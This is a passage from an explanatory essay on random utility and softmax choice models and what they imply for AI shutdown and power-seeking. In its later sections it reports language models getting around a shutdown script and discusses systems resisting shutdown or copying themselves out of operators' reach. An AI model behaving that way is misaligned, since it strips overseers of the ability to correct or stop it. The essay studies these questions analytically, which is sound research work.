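Frick and colleagues add two conditions that link one period to the next. They illustrate one with two stores whose customers have the same mix of tastes. Both stores sell ordinary milk and an organic brand, and for one week the second store also sells another organic brand. Ordinary milk gets 80% of purchases at both stores that week, so the extra brand took no customers from it. The people who bought ordinary milk must therefore have the same mix of tastes at both stores. When both stores go back to two brands the following week, the two groups of ordinary milk buyers must make the same choices on average. If merely seeing the extra brand changed what people bought later, no random utility model would fit.

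The other condition is that parents' later choices must not depend on the odds of a school lottery they entered. If losing a lottery for the first school means going to the second, a parent who prefers the first should choose the lottery over a certain place at the second, so applying reveals the same tastes whatever the odds. Frick and colleagues prove that their two conditions, together with Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms for each history of choices and some technical requirements, hold exactly when a random expected utility model fits the whole sequence.

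*Dynamic Random Choice* (Li, 2022) studies sequences of choices without lotteries, in which today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's menu. The Block–Marschak inequalities have a version for such sequences, but unlike the original, it is not sufficient for a random utility model. The overall distribution of tomorrow's choices must also not depend on today's menu. Li proves that these two conditions are sufficient if there are only three options in every period but the last.

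A softmax policy with fixed scores and fresh shocks passes both tests, because its choices on Monday and Tuesday are independent. A language model with Monday's menu in its prompt might fail, because that text could change its scores on Tuesday.

### Paying to decide early

New problems arise when today's choice determines tomorrow's menu. Suppose someone offers to store the commuter's bicycle overnight for free, for use the next morning. If the shocks are real tastes, the full menu is worth 0.094 more to her than the menu of train and bus. If only the journeys have shocks, she always accepts. But in Rust's model every action has a shock, including choosing a menu. If "accept" and "decline" each get their own Gumbel shock, she declines 47.6% of the time (ignoring discounting), even though she knows she may want the bicycle.

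Frick and colleagues call these two versions "shocks to consumption" and "shocks to actions". They consider it a basic requirement of rationality that an agent never picks a smaller menu over a larger one that contains it, except in ties. Shocks to consumption meet this requirement, but independent shocks to actions violate it. Yet Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion*, say that in the usual model with Gumbel shocks to actions, the agent always prefers to add options. Both statements are correct, because the larger menu always has the higher systematic value but the agent doesn't always choose it.

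In another example from Frick and colleagues, the agent gives up flexibility more often than not. Two PhD programs have admitted a student, who will visit both. She can commit to one before the visits or decide afterwards, and either way she starts the program at the same time. Suppose that both programs have a systematic utility of zero, that she discounts each period by a factor of 0.9, and that the shocks are Gumbel and centered at zero. (The numbers are not from the paper.)

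If she waits, she will choose between two programs two periods from now. The higher of the two shocks averages log 2, or 0.69, which is worth 0.9² × 0.69 ≈ 0.56 today. If she decides early, she will choose between two commitments one period from now. The commitments also have shocks, and the higher one averages 0.69 too, but it comes a period sooner, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.62 today. She therefore plans to decide early with probability 51.6%. If the programs had shocks but the commitments did not, deciding early would be worth 0 and waiting would still be worth 0.56, so she would always wait.

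Frick and colleagues prove that the student decides early with probability above one half whenever the shocks to actions are independent and share one distribution with a density on the whole real line. She likes deciding early because picking from two options is itself a pleasure in the model, and she discounts later pleasures. Deciding early doesn't let her enjoy the program any sooner. In reality, the information she could get from the visits makes waiting more attractive, but it has too little weight in the model to make her wait more often than not.

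In Rust's formula, future shocks raise the value of a menu. This makes it hard to interpret the shocks as mistakes, because a person doesn't look forward to her own mistakes. In *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness*, Ke (2018) models an agent that has one expected utility function and sometimes chooses wrongly. Given Ke's axioms, an analyst can recover both the agent's true utilities and its tendency to err from its choices. Softmax is the case in which Ke's measure of error-proneness is constant. Frick and colleagues point out that Ke's agent may want a smaller menu, because removing bad options gives it fewer chances to choose wrongly.

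Fudenberg and Strzalecki also consider agents that want to remove options worth less than a threshold. The more such an agent dislikes large menus, the more it prefers to put off decisions. But this doesn't restore a sensible attitude to flexibility. Frick and colleagues note that a dislike strong enough to make late decisions more likely than early ones also makes the agent pick smaller menus more often than larger ones.

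Which options get shocks also affects estimates of patience. Suppose someone can consume a good now, or wait and then choose between it and another good. Both goods have a systematic utility of zero, the shocks are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and apply only to consumption, and the true discount factor is 0.5. The higher of two such shocks averages 0.56, so waiting is worth half that, 0.28. She consumes now only when today's shock exceeds 0.28, which happens 38.9% of the time. An analyst who wrongly gives waiting its own shock needs a discount factor of 0.71 to explain the same 38.9%, because with the extra noise, waiting must be worth more to be chosen as often. Frick and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of shocks, this error exaggerates the patience of people who usually wait and the impatience of people who usually don't.

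### Would it rewrite itself?

An agent that foresees its future shocks can keep them, fix a policy now, or give something up to restrict its later menus. Which of these it should do depends on how it judges tomorrow's choice. The calculations below are not taken from the literature. They again use the commuter's menu, with new Gumbel shocks each morning.

| How she judges tomorrow's choice | Value if she stays random | Best change | Average gain |
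|---|---|---|---|
| By systematic utility, with shocks as errors | 1.575 | Always take the train | 0.425 |
| By tomorrow's tastes | 2.985 | None | 0 |
| By today's tastes | 2.152 | Always take today's favorite | 0.832 |

If her shocks are errors, she would pay up to 0.425 a morning for a device that always put her on the train. Without such a device, she would still pay up to 0.156 to have someone lock her bicycle away. If she instead respects the tastes she will have tomorrow, she should keep her options open, and she would have to be paid at least 0.408 a morning to commit to a policy.

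The third row describes someone who wants her future choices to satisfy the tastes she has today. By those tastes, tomorrow's shocks are noise, so she wants to bind herself to today's favorite. With probability 33.5%, that is the bus or the bicycle rather than the train, and she would make it her permanent choice. So an agent could have a good reason to remove its randomness and still not maximize its systematic utility. Frick and colleagues' general model allows this attitude, but their conditions for rationality exclude it because it means preferring a smaller menu.

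A softmax agent also decides at random whether to rewrite itself, because that is a choice too. Suppose the agent's shocks are errors and β = 1. The agent then accepts the rewrite 60.5% of the time if it affects only one later choice, and 98.6% of the time if it affects ten.

An agent that values entropy would lose 4.08 over ten choices by becoming deterministic, but under softmax it still accepts an offer to do so 1.7% of the time. If the change is permanent and someone repeats the offer every day, the agent has about an 81% chance of rewriting itself within 100 days, assuming that each decision looks ten choices ahead and ignores later offers. If the rewrite also leaves it with systematic utility as its only goal, it has no reason to change back. An agent might therefore lose its randomness by accident, even though keeping it would have been better by the agent's original standard.

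### Does greater capability remove randomness?

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* suggests that very capable machines look coherent to their observers. If so, the β of a softmax policy should rise with capability until the policy's choices are almost deterministic.

This is plausible if the randomness consists of errors, since a more capable agent should make smaller ones. Mukoyama shows that as the shocks shrink toward zero, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1 and the value of the menu approaches the value of that option. Pitis proves that an agent's return, excluding the entropy bonus, never falls as β rises. For example, when β rises from 1 to 3, the commuter's average systematic utility rises from 1.575 to 1.948.

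If the commuter values variety, the same change makes her worse off. By her original objective, with entropy counted at β = 1, the value of her choices falls from 2.408 to 2.155. Greater capability would help her randomize with exactly the right probabilities but give her no reason to randomize less. In her case β describes what she wants, so a higher β would mean her values had changed, not that she was better at pursuing them.

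If her mistakes save effort, the result depends on how capability changes the effort that precision takes. While precision takes as much effort as it does now, softmax is already the best she can do, so she shouldn't try to be more precise. If she could choose precisely without effort, she would always take the train and get the full 2.

An agent can also be deterministic without being capable. Setting a weak language model's temperature to zero removes the randomness but leaves any errors in the scores. Suppose the commuter's scores wrongly put the bus at 2 and the train at 1. If she always takes the option with the highest score, she loses 1 every morning. With softmax she loses 0.845, because she sometimes takes the train by chance.

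Some agents need randomness to reach their goals even if their scores are right and they place no value on variety. Pitis notes that when an agent can't fully observe its situation, a random policy can do better than any deterministic policy that always responds to the same observation in the same way. For example, a robot without a memory might have to pass two junctions that look identical. The way out is on the left at one and on the right at the other, and a wrong turn leads back to the same junction. If the robot always turns left, it gets stuck forever at the junction where the way out is on the right. If it picks left or right with equal probability, it needs two attempts per junction on average. With a memory, the robot wouldn't need to randomize, because it could try the other direction whenever it came back to the same junction.

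## Does the representation say anything about safety?

In many arguments about dangerous AI, the premise is that an advanced system will maximize some utility function, and the conclusion is that it will gather resources and resist shutdown, because these steps help with almost any goal. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) argues that this premise is too weak to tell us anything about a system's goals. If that is right, showing that every softmax policy maximizes a utility with random shocks would not be enough to show that such policies will gather resources or resist shutdown.

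### Every policy maximizes something

Any policy that picks an action for every history, meaning everything that has happened so far, maximizes expected utility for some utility function. Shah constructs one by giving the action the policy picks a utility of 1 and every other action 0, the same construction as for the commuter's states of the world. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A. Both maximize expected utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit either of them, but neither is trying to achieve anything.

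The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't rule this out, because most of them concern lotteries. Shah points out that if each action leads to a known history, the conditions only require transitive preferences over histories, and we can always meet that requirement by ranking the history the system brings about above the others. The conditions are more restrictive if the outcomes are states of the world at a single moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility depends only on such states.

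Shah's construction assumes that the history determines the action. A softmax policy meets this assumption if we count the sampler's random numbers as part of the history. Even without those numbers, every policy fits some random utility model if we count actions taken after different histories as different options, as with the delivery robot's turns.

Shocks also make the utilities harder to interpret, because systematic utilities mean something only after we fix the distribution of the shocks. Suppose a system allows shutdown 12% of the time and resists otherwise. If the shocks to the two actions are independent standard Gumbel draws, resisting must have a systematic utility about 2 higher than allowing shutdown. But if the shocks can have different averages, we could equally say that allowing shutdown has a systematic utility 5 higher and that the shock to resisting is 7 higher on average.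 This describes the same behavior but makes the system seem to favor allowing shutdown.

### When does a utility function predict anything?

We can predict a system's behavior from its utility function if the function is simple and concerns outcomes. If a robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers, we can predict that it will drive around a closed road, even in a city it has never visited. Shah accepts this, and expects a system that maximizes the expectation of an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals in most cases, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

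Random utility theory requires the distribution of utilities to be the same on every menu, so choices can refute it, as they did for the Apple Watches. But a system can pass this test without having goals. A policy that picks uniformly at random passes, and so does the twitching robot, because a ranking with twitching at the top explains everything it does.

For a deployed policy, the second reply applies if someone can offer the same options on overlapping menus. For example, an operator could block one way of resisting shutdown and see what happens to the probabilities of the others. The first reply applies to a program like the delivery robot, which calculates the expected utilities of outcomes before it applies the softmax rule. A language model scores tokens, so the first reply applies to it only if experiments show that one simple utility over outcomes predicts what it does in new situations.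 In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, fitted utilities predicted which outcomes the models chose but not how well the models worked to achieve them.

We learn little from a fit to one situation, as an experiment on shutdown shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave math problems to thirteen language models and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the prompt said that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time.

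In softmax terms, the advantage of resisting was 0.94 under the first instruction and −3.89 under the second. The formula fits both figures perfectly, but we couldn't have used it to predict one from the other. Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so some of the resistance may have been confusion about the instructions.

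### How often would a softmax policy allow shutdown?

If we do know the systematic utilities, the softmax rule gives a definite answer. Suppose resisting shutdown is better than allowing it by g, measured in shock units, so that g is β times the difference in systematic utility. The policy then allows shutdown with probability 1/(1 + exp(g)). (The calculations under this heading are not taken from the literature.)

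| Advantage of resisting, g | Probability of allowing shutdown | Average number of requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 12% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 149 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,027 |

The scale β matters as much as the utilities. If resisting shutdown has a utility 2 higher than allowing it, the policy allows shutdown 12% of the time at β = 1 but only 0.005% of the time at β = 5. The advantage of resisting can also grow with the amount of running time it preserves. A system that expects to gain 0.1 for every day it keeps running has an advantage of 10 if resisting lets it run for another 100 days.

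How often the policy complies also depends on the list of options. If there are nine ways to resist and one way to comply, all equally good, the policy complies 10% of the time. As with the buses, the figure would be 50% if the nine ways to resist shared one shock. If there were one way to resist, a designer could raise compliance to 90% by listing nine equally good ways to comply.

The probability of a rare event also depends on the shape of the shock distribution. If we replace the Gumbel shocks with normal ones of the same standard deviation, the probability of allowing shutdown changes little at g = 2, from 11.9% to 13.5%, but at g = 10 it falls from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 57 million. If a softmax sampler makes the choice, we can tell from its code which figure is right, but an analyst who has only fitted a model to ordinary choices can hardly tell from the data which distribution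 applies.

Whether the randomness helps depends on which action is irreversible. If resisting only delays shutdown and the operators can keep asking, a policy with g = 2 shuts down after 8.4 requests on average. But a system might resist by copying itself to a server that its operators can't reach. If complying has a utility 3 higher than resisting, the policy resists 4.7% of the time, which gives it a 99% chance of resisting at least once over 100 independent occasions. A deterministic maximizer with the same utilities would never resist.

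None of this shows what g is. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley that, under six conditions, an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button will reliably do so if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Training an agent to dislike tampering would violate this condition and lower g.

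The request might also change g. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and would eat it, but drops it when he asks. A system that values obedience might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

### Replacing argmax with softmax

Argmax is the rule of always taking the highest-scoring option. In an online exchange, people argued about which worries about AI would still apply if softmax replaced it. The exchange began with the worry that developers need argmax to stay competitive, but that a search for the highest score tends to find options whose scores are wrong.

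A defender of softmax replied that useful systems won't rely on argmax, because predictions about the distant future are so uncertain that taking the maximum mostly selects for noise. With a rule more like softmax, small mistakes in the utility function would matter less over long horizons, and the system's plans would converge on keeping its options open, whatever its utility function. A critic answered that the argument about shutdown still works. A powerful system with a flawed utility function would expect far more utility from continuing to run than from shutting down, so the softmax probability of resisting shutdown would be close to 1. The defender objected that this assumes the designers have already failed. The critic replied that if systems need softmax to be competitive, the original worry applies to softmax instead.

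The critic is right about shutdown when g is large. If the defender's own prediction is correct, this is more likely, because a system that prefers to keep its options open has a reason to avoid shutdown.

Softmax gives some protection against mistaken scores. Suppose a system chooses among a million plans that are all worth zero, but a mistake makes one of them look better by 10. Argmax always picks that plan, while softmax with β = 1 picks it only 2.2% of the time. If the mistake makes the plan look better by 20, softmax picks it 99.8% of the time. Softmax picks the mistaken plan more than half the time once β times the error exceeds the logarithm of the number of other plans, which is 13.8 here. The protection therefore depends on having many harmless alternatives. With only ten plans, an error of 10 makes softmax pick the mistaken one 99.96% of the time.

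*we can do better than argmax*, a 2022 post about how people who want to do good should set priorities, makes a different case for softmax. It describes the common advice to put all resources into the best option as a kind of argmax, and proposes spreading resources over several options in proportion to one's confidence in them. If everyone follows the usual advice without coordinating, returns diminish, and a field gains people faster than it gains mentors and support staff. Any single cause is also a poor fit for most people. According to the post, some people even adjust their beliefs so that the work they want to do ranks first.

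One reader replied that diminishing returns already explain why effort should vary, and a short calculation supports this. If the benefit from each cause is a weight times the logarithm of the money it gets, the best budget divides the money in proportion to the weights. With weights of exp(βv), the shares follow the softmax formula, but the donor is an ordinary maximizer and doesn't randomize. Giving 73% of a budget to one cause is different from giving all of it to that cause with probability 73%. The case for dividing a budget therefore doesn't show that an AI system should choose its actions at random.

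The argument for randomizing is stronger when an opponent can predict the chooser. Suppose there are two options, and every day an opponent gives a payoff of 0 to the one with the better record so far and 1 to the other. Someone who always picks the option with the better record earns nothing, while someone who applies softmax to the past payoffs with a small β earns about half the maximum. Softmax therefore helps the chooser pursue a goal against such an opponent, but it doesn't make the goal safer.

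### Most goals favor survival

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that a tendency to stay alive doesn't depend on argmax. In its Pac-Man example, the player can either be killed by a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and death has the highest utility in only two of them.

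| Probability of surviving | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0% | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| Softmax, β = 0.05 | 58.1% | 67.3% | 74.6% | 66.7% |

The third row and the averages are not from the paper. The average is two thirds in every row because two of the three outcomes involve surviving and each outcome gets each utility equally often. A policy that ignored the utilities and picked an outcome at random would also survive two thirds of the time. When β is very small, the policy picks almost at random, so survival is more likely than death even if death has the highest utility. The same effect can make resisting more likely than complying when there are nine ways to resist and one way to comply.

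The general theorem concerns any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B in n ways if rearranging the values of any parameter that makes A more likely than B can produce n different parameters that make B more likely than A. No two of the original parameters may share any of these n results. Then among all the rearrangements of any parameter, at least n times as many favor B as favor A.

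Turner and Tadepalli show that the condition holds for any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on expected utilities, provided that B contains n copies of A. In the Pac-Man example, the cherry and the apple are two copies of death, because swapping either one's utility with death's turns one case into the other. The theorem covers softmax over outcomes, quantilizers with a uniform base, and even agents that minimize their utility.

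The theorem doesn't automatically apply to softmax over individual actions. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has five possible first moves. If only one of them avoids death, most ways of rearranging values assigned to the moves themselves favor one of the four deadly moves. But most utility functions over later outcomes favor the safe move, because it leads to many more outcomes. A language model's sampler applies softmax to tokens, so using the theorem to predict that the model will avoid shutdown requires evidence that its token scores reflect the value of later outcomes.

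The paper lists other limits. Its authors don't yet know how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, and they say it does not prove that anyone will build a misaligned, power-seeking system. They speculate that better learning algorithms will be easier to retarget, because an algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the reward is, while one that can't get out of the first room stays there whatever the reward.

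Counting utility functions also leaves out how likely a system is to have each of them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad objects to the earlier theorems about optimal policies because an agent's behavior under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has. If a designer deliberately gives Pac-Man a utility of 10 for dying, the other five orders don't make the ghost any less likely to kill him.

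*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the utility functions that fit the agent's training. Rearranging the values of situations that never came up in training doesn't change the rewards the agent received, so the new function fits its training equally well. Suppose one such function makes shutdown optimal in a new situation. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, shutdown is no longer optimal, as long as the agent gives enough weight to the future.

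This is a better reason to expect resistance than a count over all utility functions, but training may still favor some of the remaining functions over others. For example, if developers reward obedience often enough, the simplest function that fits the training may also value obedience in new situations, and the theorems don't give the probability that it will.

### Random choice as a lack of preference

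The softmax calculations treat random choice as a noisy preference, but *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) treats it as the absence of a preference. Under the paper's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. Thornley and colleagues want an agent that prefers better results to worse ones among runs of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. They argue that an agent that doesn't care when it shuts down has no reason to resist shutdown.

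They trained simple agents to collect coins in small mazes. In one maze, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The agent plays the maze 64 times without remembering earlier rounds. Its reward in each round is the value of its coins, divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length and multiplied by

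0.9^(N − (i − 1)/2),

where i is the number of the round and N is how often the agent has already chosen this length. In the second round, repeating the first round's length multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. Because the agent can't remember its last choice, it can't alternate deliberately, so the best policy is to choose each length half the time. If it always takes the best coin available, this policy earns about 67 on average over the 64 rounds, and always choosing the same length earns 19.

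Agents with an ordinary reward learned to press the button nearly every time. Those with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and they reliably took the best coin in both kinds of run. Thornley and colleagues explain that they didn't apply softmax to estimated values because it always leaves some probability on worse actions. They wanted the agent to randomize over the length of the run but not over which coin to take.

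By their definition, however, a softmax policy has no preference between any two options, even if it takes one of them 99.9% of the time. They measure the randomness of the choice of length by its entropy in bits, which is 1 for an even split. In a further test, they varied the value of one coin from a tenth to ten times that of the other, and the entropy stayed above 0.5. But a softmax policy that allows shutdown only 12% of the time has an entropy of 0.53, so an entropy above 0.5 is compatible with a clear tendency to resist shutdown.

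An agent that picks the longer run half the time may lack a preference between the two lengths. Under a random utility model, it would instead strictly prefer one length on each draw, with half the draws favoring the longer run. EJT's test for preferential gaps can sometimes distinguish these explanations. Making the longer run better by 0.1 raises its probability from 50% to 52.5% under softmax with β = 1, but an agent that lacks a preference need not respond.

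Detecting such a small change reliably would take about 3,000 choices, so it is easier to make a larger improvement. We can estimate how large it needs to be from the agent's choices between runs of the same length. If the agent chooses a run with one extra coin 99% of the time over another of the same length, then under softmax, when it is evenly split between two runs of different lengths, adding one coin to either should make it choose that run 99% of the time.

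### Larger models and the price of more time

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of reward to neural networks that navigate mazes and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A typical prompt for the language models describes a writing task and offers four options. The default run can produce a text that scores 7 or 6, and a longer run can produce one that scores 10 or 8. Before training, Qwen chose a longer run 99.5% of the time and Llama 78.9%. After training, Qwen did so 48.7% of the time on new tasks and Llama 50.2%, and both models nearly always chose the better text for the run length they picked.

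No softmax rule based on the scores could produce this pattern. If a one-point difference nearly always decides the choice between two short runs, a three-point difference should also decide the choice between a short run and a long one. A random utility model can produce the pattern if both long runs rank above both short ones on half the draws and below them on the other half, with the better run of each length always ranked above the worse one. So the trained models' even splits are evidence against independent shocks to each option, but not against random tastes in general.

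We can distinguish random tastes from a lack of preference by checking whether the agent pays to change the odds. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that lacks a preference wouldn't, and they compare doing so to freely deciding to flip a coin and then paying to bias it. An agent whose tastes strongly favor one length on each draw would pay half the time, whenever the draw favored the length that the payment makes more likely.

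Cullen and colleagues tested this with prompts in which shutdown could come early or late. In one prompt, a speech scores 4 if shutdown comes early, which has a 60% chance, and 9 if it comes late. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but makes the speech a point worse whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that is neutral about length should never do it.

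| | Average probability of paying, before training | After training | Prompts where paying is the likelier choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 29.7% | 59.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama | 41.8% | 22.7% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The results after training are well above zero but well below the 50% expected under strong random tastes, although weaker tastes could give a similar figure. A softmax agent that values both lengths equally would pay 26.9% of the time if the cost were worth 1 in shock units, which is close to the models' rate. Qwen's answers to other prompts also fit this description. It favored changing the odds when that improved the score for both lengths, and was nearly indifferent when the scores stayed the same. Llama was less consistent, since it remained reluctant to change the odds even when doing so improved both scores.

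If this is right, Qwen has learned a neutral ranking and sometimes departs from it at random. These departures could matter in practice, because a model with a 29.7% chance of paying on each of ten independent occasions would have a 97% chance of paying at least once.

Lowering the temperature would reduce the departures. At a quarter of the original temperature, a 29.7% probability falls to 3.1%, while a 48.7% chance of choosing the longer run falls only to 44.8%. These figures are not from the paper, and they treat each average as if it came from a single prompt. At a temperature of zero, the model would almost never pay, but it would also choose the same length every time it saw the same prompt. By Thornley and colleagues' definition, it would then have a preference about length, although its scores would not have changed.

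The training also lowers the quality of the work. In the writing task, choosing the best text of each length half the time gives an average score of 8.5, whereas always choosing the longer one gives 10. Cullen and colleagues count both policies as fully useful because they compare each result with the best possible for the length chosen. By this measure, their trained maze agents scored 0.74 in new mazes, against 0.67 for ordinary agents with one algorithm and 0.64 with the other, but they didn't necessarily collect more coins. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Cullen and colleagues expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense too, and plan to test this.

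They also plan to test language models that act as agents on computers, where the effect of a random draw could last beyond a single answer. Suppose a model reasons before acting and happens to write that it needs more time. That sentence stays in its prompt and can influence everything it does afterward. A model that is neutral before it starts writing could then give up other things to delay shutdown for the rest of the task.
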